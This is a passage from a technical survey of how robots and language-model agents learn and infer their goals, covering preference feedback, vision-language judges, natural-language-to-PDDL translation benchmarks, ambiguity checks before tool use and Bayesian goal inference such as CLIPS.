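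The policy learns by hindsight relabelling, in which the algorithm treats a state the robot actually reached as if it had been the goal. As in Kaelbling's DG-learning, a robot that sets out for the hall but ends up in the kitchen can still learn from the trip. Changing the goal label to "kitchen" makes the recording an example of how to get there. Every state along the way can be relabelled as a goal too, so a trip of ten steps provides 55 examples of the form "in this state, with that later state as the goal, take this action". HuGE trains a goal-conditioned policy to imitate these examples, which include trips to the hall once exploration has reached it.

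Wrong answers do limited damage because these examples contain no human answers. Suppose people keep saying that a corner of the bedroom is closer to the hall than the doorway is. HuGE wastes time sending the robot to the corner, but the recordings are still correct examples of how to get there. A robot that maximised a reward learned from the same answers might go to the corner and stay there. Torne and colleagues tested this in a simulated building with four rooms, where the start was about 1.6 units from the goal. They added random errors with a spread of 1 to the distances used to generate the simulated answers. The learned model then had three peaks, only one at the goal. HuGE explored around all three and still learned to reach the goal, though it took longer.

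This protection depends on knowing the goal in advance. The annotators see the goal state on the screen, and the finished policy receives it as an input. Their answers only guide the robot's exploration, so collecting more of them cannot correct a badly chosen goal state. In dynamical distance learning, the person chooses the target. A wrong choice sends the robot to the wrong place, but the next choice can correct the error.

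### Simulated and human answers

Most of the comparisons between HuGE and other methods used a program in place of people. These are the average final distances to the goal over four runs, where lower is better:

| Simulated task | HuGE | Comparisons as a reward | Dynamical distance learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 8.5 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
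| Opening three things in a kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 11.28 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.63 |

The gaps are large, but the methods also trained the policy in different ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of using answers only for exploration. In the four-room task, HuGE needed about half as many answers as dynamical distance learning. When questions came only once every 500 attempts, three out of four runs of dynamical distance learning failed altogether.

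In the main test with real people, 109 volunteers in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers about the simulated kitchen. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers and their collaborators, and most had no reason to know how the algorithm worked. The robot learned better from their answers than from the simulated ones, perhaps because people noticed kinds of progress that the program's simple distance formula missed. It also learned better from the volunteers' answers than from the 1,670 given by four annotators, though the volunteers gave about a thousand more.

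On a real robot arm, one annotator gave about 130 answers while the arm learned to pick up and place an object, and 150 while it learned to draw the letter U. The arm started from five human demonstrations for each task. These results show that the method can work outside simulation, but two tasks on one robot give little evidence of how reliably it does.

All of this assumed that the robot was returned to the start after every attempt. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) removed that requirement with GEAR, a system that sends the robot alternately to the goal and back to the start, and continues training whether or not anyone is answering questions. Without resets, HuGE often chose intermediate targets that the robot couldn't reach from where it was. GEAR therefore considers a target only if similar trips are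 common enough in the robot's recordings, and then favours the targets that people judged closer to the goal.

Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered the questions for two real robots. A wheeled robot learned to cross a furnished room with 453 answers from 40 people over eight hours, and an arm learned to push a bowl with 200 answers from 22 people in one hour. Both robots started from about ten demonstrations, and someone had to free the bowl from a corner roughly every half hour. The comparisons with other methods again used simulated answers. In a separate simulated test with human answers, non-experts did as well as experts, but the researchers had first rejected 12 of the 78 crowd workers for failing requirements that included control questions.

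### Photographs against clips

Most preference methods compare trajectories, according to the review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The best-known example is the earlier method that used 750 comparisons, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips and used the Bradley-Terry model to fit a reward function. Their version of the model uses the sum of the rewards over each clip, whereas HuGE uses a negative distance.

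Comparing photographs instead of video clips doesn't seem to save much time per answer. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds for a pair of clips. HuGE's volunteers took a little under two minutes for 30 pairs of pictures, or just under four seconds each. Any saving has to come from needing fewer answers, as with the ten picks for the valve. Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human answers for each simulated robot task, though those tasks were different.

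Christiano and colleagues also tried replacing the clips with single frames in the simulated robot tasks, and needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. These results count against single frames for tasks like running, in which every step earns reward. They are less relevant to errands, because the frames came from anywhere in an attempt, not just its end.

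Some tasks can't be taught through end states. A backflip, for example, begins and ends with a robot upright, so a photograph of the final state can't distinguish it from standing still. Christiano and colleagues instead taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 clip comparisons made in less than an hour.

People who compare clips also pay attention to where the clips end. Suppose two clips show the robot carrying the suitcase for four steps at −1 each. The totals are equal, so the usual formula predicts an even split, but if one clip ends at the door of the hall and the other by the bed, most people will choose the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the values of the start and end states influenced people's choices separately from the rewards collected in between. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for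 RLHF* (2025) tried different wordings of the question, and people's choices correlated with the change in state value under all of them. *SP3O* (2026), a recent method for learning directly from comparisons, takes up the same criticism of summed rewards. Feedback on trajectories is thus partly feedback on end states, and an algorithm that only adds up rewards will misinterpret it.

A photograph of the end state can leave out two things that a full recording would show. One is damage along the way, such as a scrape on a wall outside the picture, though sometimes the evidence remains, as in the drawing task, where every wrong stroke stayed on the board. The other is how much the result depended on luck. If a robot throws the suitcase down the stairs ten times and it lands upright in the hall once, a photograph of that landing looks as good as one of a careful delivery.

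The learning algorithms don't fully correct for luck either. Dynamical distance learning leaves the nine failed throws out of its estimate of the distance to the hall. Hindsight relabelling turns them into examples of reaching other places and keeps the lucky throw as an example of reaching the hall. A recording of a single attempt might not reveal the problem, though a person would at least see the throw. The surest remedy is to show the person the results of several attempts with the same policy.

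### Vision-language models as judges

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly replaced the human judge with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. In *VLM-AR3L* (2026), the model receives a written goal and two images, and judges whether the second image is more likely to achieve the goal. Two small models listed in the paper answer in under 0.4 seconds, about a tenth of the time a person takes.

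*GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) gives such a model much the same role as the person in dynamical distance learning. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compares recent images with the best one found so far. Images that win enter a list of up to ten candidates, and the robot's target is the candidate with the highest rating. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, whose formula for the expected score is the Bradley-Terry model with 10 in place of e. With the usual chess settings, a candidate rated 1,200 has a 76% chance of beating one rated 1,000. If it loses, the ratings become about 1,176 and 1,024, so a single wrong answer doesn't change the target.

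On seven simulated tasks, GoalLadder succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 45% for RL-VLM-F, the best competing method. RL-VLM-F needs more answers because it trains a reward model on them, but Zakharov and Whiteson limited it to the number GoalLadder used. The result therefore shows that GoalLadder works better when answers are limited, but doesn't show how well RL-VLM-F would do with more. GoalLadder needed about 4,500 answers per robot task, which a model can easily provide but would take a person roughly five hours at four seconds each. GoalLadder works only if a single image can show whether the task is done.

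Small vision language models make many mistakes when comparing images. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested two models with 8 and 16 billion parameters on 10,000 comparisons for each of seven simulated tasks. Accuracy ranged from 48% for opening a drawer to 75% for opening a microwave, while always choosing the second image would have scored 49.5%. The larger model chose the second image in at least 80% of its answers on every task it was given. Asking each question in both orders and discarding contradictory answers would expose this bias.

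Some comparisons have no clear answer. One picture may show the robot firmly gripping a barely open drawer, while another may show the drawer further open but out of the robot's grip. Which picture is closer to the goal depends on whether the judge gives more weight to control or to progress.

Müller and Kudenko protect the robot from bad answers by a different route from HuGE's. They turn the model's answers into a score Φ for each state and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the ordinary reward for success, using the result by Andrew Ng and colleagues on rewards that are differences in score. Over an attempt, the discounted additions cancel in pairs:

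[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

provided that the score of the final state is 0. Every attempt from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the order of the policies doesn't change. In one test the researchers made every answer wrong, and the robot still learned to open a door. Answers that were right at least 60% of the time made learning faster. As with HuGE, the protection requires a separate definition of success, which in this case is a reward for reaching the true goal.

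Another approach is to train a specialised judge. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a success signal at the end doesn't show whether the robot is making progress, standing still or undoing its work at a given moment. Many such models learn progress from expert demonstrations, in which later frames are usually closer to the goal. Failed attempts don't have that order, so *Robometer* (2026) combines progress labels for frames with comparisons between whole trajectories, which can include failures. Its dataset has a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) compared several ways of training such models under the same conditions and found that simple ranking objectives were more accurate than more elaborate ones.

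All of these judges estimate how close the agent is to a goal that somebody has already put into words. Even a perfect judge couldn't tell from the instruction "put the suitcase in the hall" whether the owner would rather have it by the front door or by the stairs. The owner still has to answer a few questions about which end state they prefer, even if a model answers the thousands about progress.

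### When not every goal can be met

Soft goals let the owner say what to give up. The standard form gives each one a weight, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest total weight of achieved goals minus the cost of its actions. Goals without a weight remain compulsory. Suppose the robot must deliver the suitcase and then has six minutes left for three soft goals:

| Soft goal | Weight | Minutes needed |
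|---|---|---|
| Plants watered | 6 | 6 |
| Lights off | 4 | 3 |
| Bedroom door shut | 3 | 2 |

The robot can water the plants for 6 points, or switch off the lights and shut the door for 7, so it leaves the plants dry. If the owner had only ranked the three goals, the robot couldn't have known whether the top one outweighs the other two together, but it could learn this from the owner's choice between the two end states. If the owner picks "plants watered, lights on, door open", then watering the plants should have a greater weight than the other two goals combined, and the weights in the table are wrong.

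A planner that can only minimise costs can also handle soft goals. The programmer makes each goal compulsory but adds an action that gives it up, at a cost equal to the goal's weight. Giving up the plants costs 6 and giving up the other two costs 7, so the lowest-cost plan is the same as before. Like the value of success v in the choice between the plans for 10 and 1,000, the weight is the cost above which the owner would rather do without the goal.

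Weights keep the owner's task manageable. With ten soft goals, the owner sets ten weights instead of ranking 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. But adding up weights assumes that the value of one goal doesn't depend on the others. This assumption fails for the traveller who wants both shoes in the suitcase but would rather pack neither than one. Each shoe must then have a negative weight, so packing both scores lower than packing none, even though the traveller prefers to pack both.

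Choosing different goals fixes the problem. A weight of 5 for "both shoes are in the suitcase" and 1 for "the shoes are in the same place" gives 6 points for packing both, 1 for leaving both together by the bed, and 0 for packing one. These scores match the traveller's preferences, but only because somebody noticed that the traveller cared about the shoes as a pair and wrote the goals accordingly.

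## Turning a sentence into a formal goal

Few people will put weights on soft goals or write other formulas. They will say something like "put the books away", and a program has to turn that sentence into facts that a planner can test. Researchers increasingly use language models for this translation and conventional software for the planning. The planning software guarantees that any plan it returns reaches the translated goal.

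### From a sentence to facts

Planning software usually reads PDDL, the language that Davidson and colleagues adapted for their games. A PDDL task has a domain file and a problem file. The domain file defines which facts can be true in a certain kind of world, and what each action requires and changes. The problem file lists the objects, the facts true at the start, and the goal.

Suppose three books lie on a living-room table and the room has two bookcases, A and B. The robot can take a book from the table if its gripper is empty, and it can put a book it is holding into a bookcase. If s is the set of facts that are true now, an action a is possible when s contains everything a requires, and the next state is

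(s − del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) contains the facts that the action makes false and add(a) the facts it makes true. Taking book 1 deletes "book 1 is on the table" and "the gripper is empty", and adds "the robot is holding book 1". The planner searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true.

Someone still has to decide what "away" means. Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021), in *BEHAVIOR*, wrote formal goals for 100 household chores in simulated homes, and gave two definitions of each because people understand the same chore differently. In a later version of the benchmark, BEHAVIOR-1K's *re shelving library books 0* starts with three books on a table and requires that for every book there is a bookcase it is inside. BEHAVIOR-1K's *stock grocery shelves 0* has the reverse order, with one shelf that must hold every can of cat food. Applied to the books, the two patterns give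 different goals:

| Meaning | Goal in PDDL | Arrangements that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every book is in some bookcase | `(forall (?b - book) (exists (?c - bookcase) (inside ?b ?c)))` | 8 |
| One bookcase holds every book | `(exists (?c - bookcase) (forall (?b - book) (inside ?b ?c)))` | 2 |

The planner can achieve either goal in six actions. Given the goal in the upper row, it may well put the first and third books in A and the second in B, since all eight arrangements take equally long. If each bookcase has room for only two more books, no plan can achieve the goal in the lower row, but six arrangements still satisfy the goal in the upper row. The owner didn't say whether the books belong together, so the translator has to choose between the two goals.

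### Parsing, solving and meaning

If a translation lacks a bracket, the planner can't read it. The planner can read "Every book is on the table and in a bookcase", but no plan achieves it, because the robot has to take a book off the table to shelve it. "No book is on the table" is achievable, but the shortest plan takes five actions and ends with the third book still in the robot's gripper.

A test that only runs a planner on the output would count this last translation as a success. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) pairs 145,918 English descriptions with correct problem files to catch such cases. The tasks come from three standard planning domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, while others summarise, for instance by asking for all the blocks in one tower.

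Comparing the generated file with the correct one word by word doesn't work, because one goal can take many forms. The benchmark's algorithm instead works in three steps:

1. It turns each file into a graph that links every fact to the objects it is about.
2. It adds to each goal all the facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached. If there are only three blocks and the goal is "1 on 2, 2 on 3", then block 3 must be on the table, nothing can be on block 1, and the gripper must be empty. A file that lists all five facts therefore has the same goal as one that lists two.
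3. It looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the graphs identical.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of matching a generated file to a correct one. In the correct file, block a starts on b, c stands alone, and the goal is b on c. In the generated file, y starts on z, x stands alone, and the goal is z on x. Renaming y, z and x as a, b and c makes the files identical. If the generated goal were y on x, a planner could still solve the problem, but no renaming would make the files match. When a description asks for a tower of three without naming the blocks, the algorithm matches the start and the goal separately, so it accepts a tower of any three blocks.

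The original results were poor. GPT-4o's files were usually solvable but seldom correct, and the best model, a version of Gemma 2 that Zuo and colleagues had trained on the task, reached 34.2%. Part of the gap had little to do with goals. The models kept adding object types to files for domains that have none, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey from August, still quotes the old scores as evidence of the main difficulty, but Rosa and colleagues have since tested newer models on 60 of the problems:

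| Model | Parses | Has a plan | Means the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024 test) | 96.1% | 94.4% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer tests allowed up to three attempts with feedback on errors, but the extra attempts explain little of the improvement. On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 was correct 93.2% of the time and Opus 4.7 96.7%.

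Rosa and colleagues also tried tasks in PDDL 2.1, which adds time, numbers and a quantity to minimise or maximise. Between 93% and 100% of the two strongest models' files passed every automatic check, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. The true error rate is unknown because this comparison was stricter and rejected some files that differed from the reference only in how they were written. Some files were certainly wrong. One request was for a rover to deliver soil data and minimise its recharges, but GPT-4.1-mini's file left out the requirement to minimise recharges.

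All these tests supply the domain file, which lists the facts the model can use. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the model must also work out the facts and the rules for actions.

### Requests that have no translation

Unlike the descriptions in Planetarium, an ordinary request may have no correct translation. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of Filuta AI, which uses planners to test video games. More than half came from people who had no experience of PDDL and hadn't seen the domain files. The planner's vocabulary could express 45 of the goals, such as "Eliminate bot b1", but not the other 45. For example, "jump ten times" needs a count of jumps, and "build an army of 5 tanks" doesn't specify which of the game's tanks to build.

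The six models, all from 2025, gave the right response to between 92% and 96% of the goals, so the best and worst differed by about three answers. Each wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible requests. These errors are worse than needless refusals, because the planner will achieve whatever goal the model wrote. They were much more common before Balyo and colleagues added a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible to the prompt.

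The marking was lenient in places. A refusal counted as correct whatever reason the model gave, and some of the expressible goals were almost PDDL already, such as parking car_00 at curb_0 with car_07 behind it. The expressible set also included "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible", although "as fast as possible" doesn't describe an end state.

### Inferring the end state before allowing a tool

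Agents that work with calendars and email need a goal before they can choose their tools. *GIST-CMTF* (Babu and Shukla, 2026) builds on causal minimal tool filtering (CMTF). CMTF describes each tool by the facts it requires and the facts it produces, as PDDL does for actions, and shows the language model only the tool it needs for the next step towards a known goal. If the goal is wrong, the filter leads the agent efficiently to the wrong result, a failure that Babu and Shukla call wrong-goal execution.

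GIST-CMTF adds a step before the filter. Given the request "handle my appointment", a language model proposes possible end states in the same vocabulary as the tools: the appointment's details found, summarised, updated or deleted. Each has a confidence score. The system treats the request as ambiguous if the top score is below one threshold or its lead over the second-highest score is below another. For example, with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.2, scores of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 would fail both tests. The check can also take account of missing details, vague verbs such as "handle", and actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting.

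When a request is ambiguous, the filter shows the agent only one tool, which asks the user a question. Like any other tool, it has a requirement ("the goal is ambiguous") and an effect ("the goal is specified"). After the user answers, the filter shows the next calendar tool.

Babu and Shukla tested six methods with seven language models on 120 tasks, for a total of 5,040 runs. The table compares GIST-CMTF with two methods that infer a goal and pursue it without checking whether the request is ambiguous. One picks the goal with the highest confidence, and the other picks the goal whose description is most similar to the request.

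| Type of request | Tasks | Most confident goal | Most similar goal | GIST-CMTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | 40 | 90.4% | 98.9% | 94.6% |
| Ambiguous goal | 40 | 52.9% | 50.0% | 97.5% |
| Missing detail, such as which file to share | 30 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Question needed before anything else | 10 | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 120 | 80.1% | 82.9% | 97.0% |

Overall, the agent pursued a wrong goal in 2.5% of runs with GIST-CMTF, compared with 19.4% and 16.7% with the other two methods. Nearly all the improvement came from ambiguous requests. On clear requests, the agent with GIST-CMTF asked an unnecessary question 16.8% of the time and succeeded less often than with the similarity method.

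The filter partly caused the problem. When the agent could see all 32 tools and had no filter, no run ended at a wrong goal, although weaker models often failed in other ways. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 97.5% of the tasks without a filter, 88.3% with a filter aimed at the most confident goal, and 100% with GIST-CMTF. Weaker models benefited far more from GIST-CMTF. The smaller Nova 2 Lite went from 25.8% with all tools to 89.2% with GIST-CMTF. The tasks were artificial, with simulated tools and a fixed set of possible goals, and real users may give answers that leave the goal unclear.

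### The right goal for a different world

People can also state a goal that is right for the world they imagine but wrong for the agent's. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent with two switches. The left switch leads to an unsafe end state and the right one to a safe end state, but the supervisor believes the reverse. In this example rewards attach to actions, and the agent can't act once it reaches an end state, so the supervisor can reward only the presses. Any reward function that looks right to the supervisor makes the agent press left and reach the unsafe state. No reward function works in both the imagined world and the real one, because each requires a different press.

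The goal "be in the safe state" would work in both, because the agent can use its own knowledge of the switches to reach it. Goals fail when a person leaves out something that seems obvious given how they picture the world. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea, expecting it to climb a ladder and fetch the good tea leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, so it makes tea with poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard. This achieves the stated goal, "tea is made", but disappoints the user.

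A stated goal is called misaligned if the robot has at least one plan that achieves it without achieving everything the user wanted. Whether a goal is misaligned therefore depends on the robot's abilities and surroundings as well as the wording. Asking the user "is that all you want?" doesn't help much, since few people who ask for tea would think to add that it should contain water.

In their remedy, the user gives the robot a plan, and the robot works out what would be true after the plan was carried out in the world the user imagines. For the tea, the result might include "good leaves used", "ladder used" and "ladder beside the cupboard". The user's real goal must be among these facts. If the robot can achieve all of them, it does so without asking anything. Otherwise it asks whether individual facts are part of the goal until it finds a plan that achieves every fact the user has confirmed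 and every fact it hasn't asked about, or until it learns that it can't achieve the real goal.

The order of the questions depends partly on how well each fact would explain the effort in the user's plan. The probability that a fact belongs to the goal is proportional to e^(−β × gap), where the gap is how many more steps the user's plan has than the shortest plan that would achieve both the stated goal and that fact in the imagined world. Suppose the user's plan has five steps because it sends the robot up a ladder for good tea leaves, while plain tea takes two. A user who doesn't care about the leaves would have little reason to include the climb. If the shortest plan for tea with good leaves also takes five steps, the gap is 0 and that fact gets a weight of 1. If "the cup is on the counter" adds no steps to making plain tea, the gap is 3 and, with β = 1, the weight is about 0.05.

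The robot asked an average of 4.2 questions about the tea. Mechergui and Sreedharan also deleted one goal fact from each of 25 standard planning problems, and the robot needed no questions in 13 of them. It saved very few questions in the block-stacking problems, asking 5.9 instead of 7 in one case. The method also assumes that the robot knows what the user believes about it, which a real robot would have to find out.

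### Recovering the missing goals

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested whether language models can do the same job. In its example, a user asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the user's current account, which triggers overdraft fees.

The researchers generated 500 planning problems in five domains. Each true goal had two to six facts, and the robot received a version with one to five of them removed. The researchers also added two to four false facts to the simulated user's beliefs about the starting state. Each language model received both versions of the starting state, the robot's incomplete goal and the user's plan, and had to name every fact in the true goal. None of the models asked a question unless the prompt told them to.

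In a second experiment, each model asked questions before answering. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, another language model, played the user and knew the true goal. These are the shares of answers that named every goal fact and nothing else, with the same wording in the final prompt:

| Domain | Gemma-4-26B, no questions | Gemma-4-26B, with answers | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen3.5-27B, with answers |
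|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Serving snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driving lorries | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Answers to the questions helped a lot with blocks but hardly at all elsewhere, and Qwen did worse in four domains. One reason is that the models added facts the user didn't want more often after the questions than before. Gemma's rate rose from 17% of its outputs to 33%, and Qwen's from 11% to 36%. When Sikes and Sreedharan counted only the facts missing from the robot's goal, Gemma improved in all five domains.

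The simulated user was also unreliable. It sometimes listed the whole goal, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes claimed the incomplete list in the problem file was exhaustive. The poor results after questioning may therefore be due to the simulated user's bad answers as much as the models' bad reasoning. Both models are also small, and the study included no large commercial models.

### What an exact check covers

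Once a goal is in PDDL, a program such as the plan checker VAL can verify a plan action by action, without human judgment. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tests agents that see only a plain English description of the task, by checking their plans against a hidden formal version. The researchers can rely on the hidden version because they started with it and had GPT-5 write the English from it. A user who asks for the books to be put away starts with the English, so there is no existing formal version to check a PDDL translation against.

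The check is also only as accurate as the facts it receives. In BEHAVIOR, the simulator has the exact position of each book and can compute whether it is inside a bookcase. A robot in a real home has to infer this from camera images, and the check does not detect mistakes in that inference.

No plan checker can detect a wrong goal. If the owner wanted the books together and the translator wrote "every book is in some bookcase", the checker will accept a plan that puts them in bookcases A, B and A. Rosa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare each formal task with the original request, and checked 24 of its verdicts by hand. The model was right in 13 cases. It accepted three unfaithful translations, including the one that left out the rover's recharges, and rejected eight faithful ones.

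They suggest explaining the formal version back to the user, who can then correct it. The user study by Rani and colleagues suggests that a preview of the result may be easier to judge than a formula. For the books, the robot could show the owner two arrangements that satisfy the formal goal, one with all three books in the same bookcase and one with them split across bookcases, and ask whether both are acceptable.

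## Inferring the goal from words and actions together

The instruction "Put the books away" doesn't specify whether the books belong together. But if the owner has just put two of the three books in bookcase A and asks the robot to put the last one away, the owner's actions are good evidence that it belongs there too. Translating only the sentence into a formal goal ignores that evidence.

The alternative is to treat a statement as evidence, with the robot considering which goals would have led someone both to say these words and to act as they did. Linguists call this kind of interpretation pragmatic. The idea comes from the philosophy of language, where Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers are trying to cooperate. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a classic example, that someone who asks whether you can pass the salt usually wants you to pass it. In *Pragmatic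 Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) give the example of "Can you hold that door?", which normally refers to the door the speaker is heading for, not the one they have just passed.

### Three of those

Bayes' rule combines the evidence:

P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | goal) × P(actions | goal).

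The first factor on the right, the prior, is how likely the goal was before the robot observed the words and actions. The other two are how likely someone with that goal would be to say these words and to take these actions. The robot computes the product for every goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a person nods towards a cupboard of plates and glasses and says "bring three of those". They want the table set for three, either with plates and cutlery or with glasses and a jug of juice. Both goals are equally likely at first, and the words fit both equally well. But the person has just opened the cutlery drawer, which has probability 0.8 under the first goal and 0.2 under the second.

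| | Plates and cutlery | Glasses and juice |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Bring three of those" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Opening the cutlery drawer | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Probability of the goal | 80% | 20% |

The words make no difference here, and any other number in place of 0.3 would give the same result. If the person instead says "bring three glasses", the words do matter. Someone who wants plates would say that only by mistake, so its likelihood might be 0.003 under the first goal and 0.3 under the second. The products are then 0.0012 and 0.03, and the probability of glasses and juice is 96%, despite the evidence from the cutlery drawer.

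Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the words and actions are independent evidence given the goal. Someone who says "I'm getting the forks" while opening the drawer gives the robot one clue, but the formula would count it twice.

### Where the 0.8 comes from

To estimate how likely an action is under a goal, most researchers use the noisily rational model of a person. The person usually takes the action that serves the goal best but sometimes takes a worse one, and the more costly a mistake is, the rarer it is:

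P(action | goal) = e^(−β × cost of action) / sum of e^(−β × cost) over all available actions.

The cost is the total effort of reaching the goal when starting with that action, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model again. For example, if setting out plates and cutlery takes four steps starting at the drawer and six starting at the fridge, a person with β = 0.7 starts at the drawer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 0.80. For glasses and juice the step counts are reversed, so the probability of starting at the drawer is about 0.20.

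With β = 2, the same two numbers would be 0.98 and 0.02, and a single opened drawer would nearly settle which goal the person has. With β = 0, people act at random, so the robot learns nothing by watching them. By choosing β, the programmer decides how much weight to give an action, often without data on the person being watched.

### Keys, doors and gems

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applies the rule to a maze puzzle in which a human has to reach one of four coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each door needs a key of the same colour. A robot can fetch keys and unlock doors but can't pick up gems. For each gem, the program plans the most efficient way for the human and robot to reach it together and picks out the steps worth mentioning, such as handing over a key. The language model GPT-3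 then estimates how likely someone would be to describe those steps in the words the human used, while the planner supplies the likelihood of the actions.

In one maze, the human says "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The green gem is already within reach, so someone who wanted it would not have needed to ask. The red gem is closer to the red door, so someone who wanted it would have asked for the red door to be unlocked instead. The program puts most of the probability on the yellow and blue gems, although the human never mentioned a gem.

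Across 20 such scenes, the program gave the true gem an average probability of 64% after the instruction but before any movement, compared with 25% without the instruction. The instruction made less difference as the scene went on. The averages with and without it were 65% and 55% by the middle, and 99% and 98% by the end. The researchers also had 120 people judge the scenes, half of them without the instructions. The program's probabilities correlated with the people's average judgements at 0.97 with instructions and 0.93 without, after the researchers had chosen the noise level that fitted best.

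This program only watched, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then built one that helps, called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search). CLIPS assumes that the human has planned what each of them will do but mentions only a few important steps. It ignores its own actions when updating its probabilities. Otherwise, a robot that had been standing still might take its own inaction as evidence that the human's goal requires no help.

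CLIPS can act before settling on one goal by picking the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals it still considers possible. In one puzzle with two red doors, the human asks the robot to unlock a red door, and CLIPS chooses the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem. When no action suits every goal, waiting may be better. If fetching plates saves the person ten steps when the robot is right and adds 20 when it is wrong, helping is worthwhile only if the robot is more than two-thirds sure. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same problem for a helper in a block-building game, which has to recognise the goal early enough to be useful but can incur a large penalty for an early mistake.

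### How well CLIPS helped

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles and on 25 household problems with six to twelve possible goals each. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the robot has to work out that it needs three of each. In one gem puzzle, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the gem, and CLIPS fetches both.

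The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions, and with a literal listener that carried out the instruction without considering the goal. They also tried GPT-4V, a 2023 model that takes images and text, on the puzzles. Precision is the share of the robot's help that belonged to the best plan, and recall is the share of the best plan's help that the robot gave.

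| Method | Puzzles: probability of true goal | Puzzles: precision / recall | Household: probability of true goal | Household: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 / 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.59 / 0.96 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 / 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.61 / 0.84 |
| Literal listener | – | 0.65 / 0.54 | – | 0.64 / 0.70 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 / 0.37 | – | – |
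| Human judges | 0.67 | 0.83 / 0.85 | – | – |

For the puzzles, the literal listener's figures are from the better of two versions. Guessing among four gems gives 0.25, so inferring the goal from actions alone was hardly better than chance at the moment the human spoke. A hundred people also judged the puzzles. CLIPS's answers correlated with their average answers at 0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for the best way to help, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for the typical participant.

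The test favoured CLIPS in some respects. The researchers wrote the problems to include ambiguous and incomplete instructions, so the literal listener's failures don't show how often literal readings fail in everyday life. The robots helped a simulated human, a program that followed a joint plan much as CLIPS assumes people do. GPT-4V saw only the last frame of each scene and had no worked examples. Models have also improved greatly since then.

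### A builder that never sees the plan

CLIPS can check every goal because there are at most twelve. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for a task with more than 10^400 goals. The assistant works alongside a person building a house in Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant sees only the blocks already there and what the person does.

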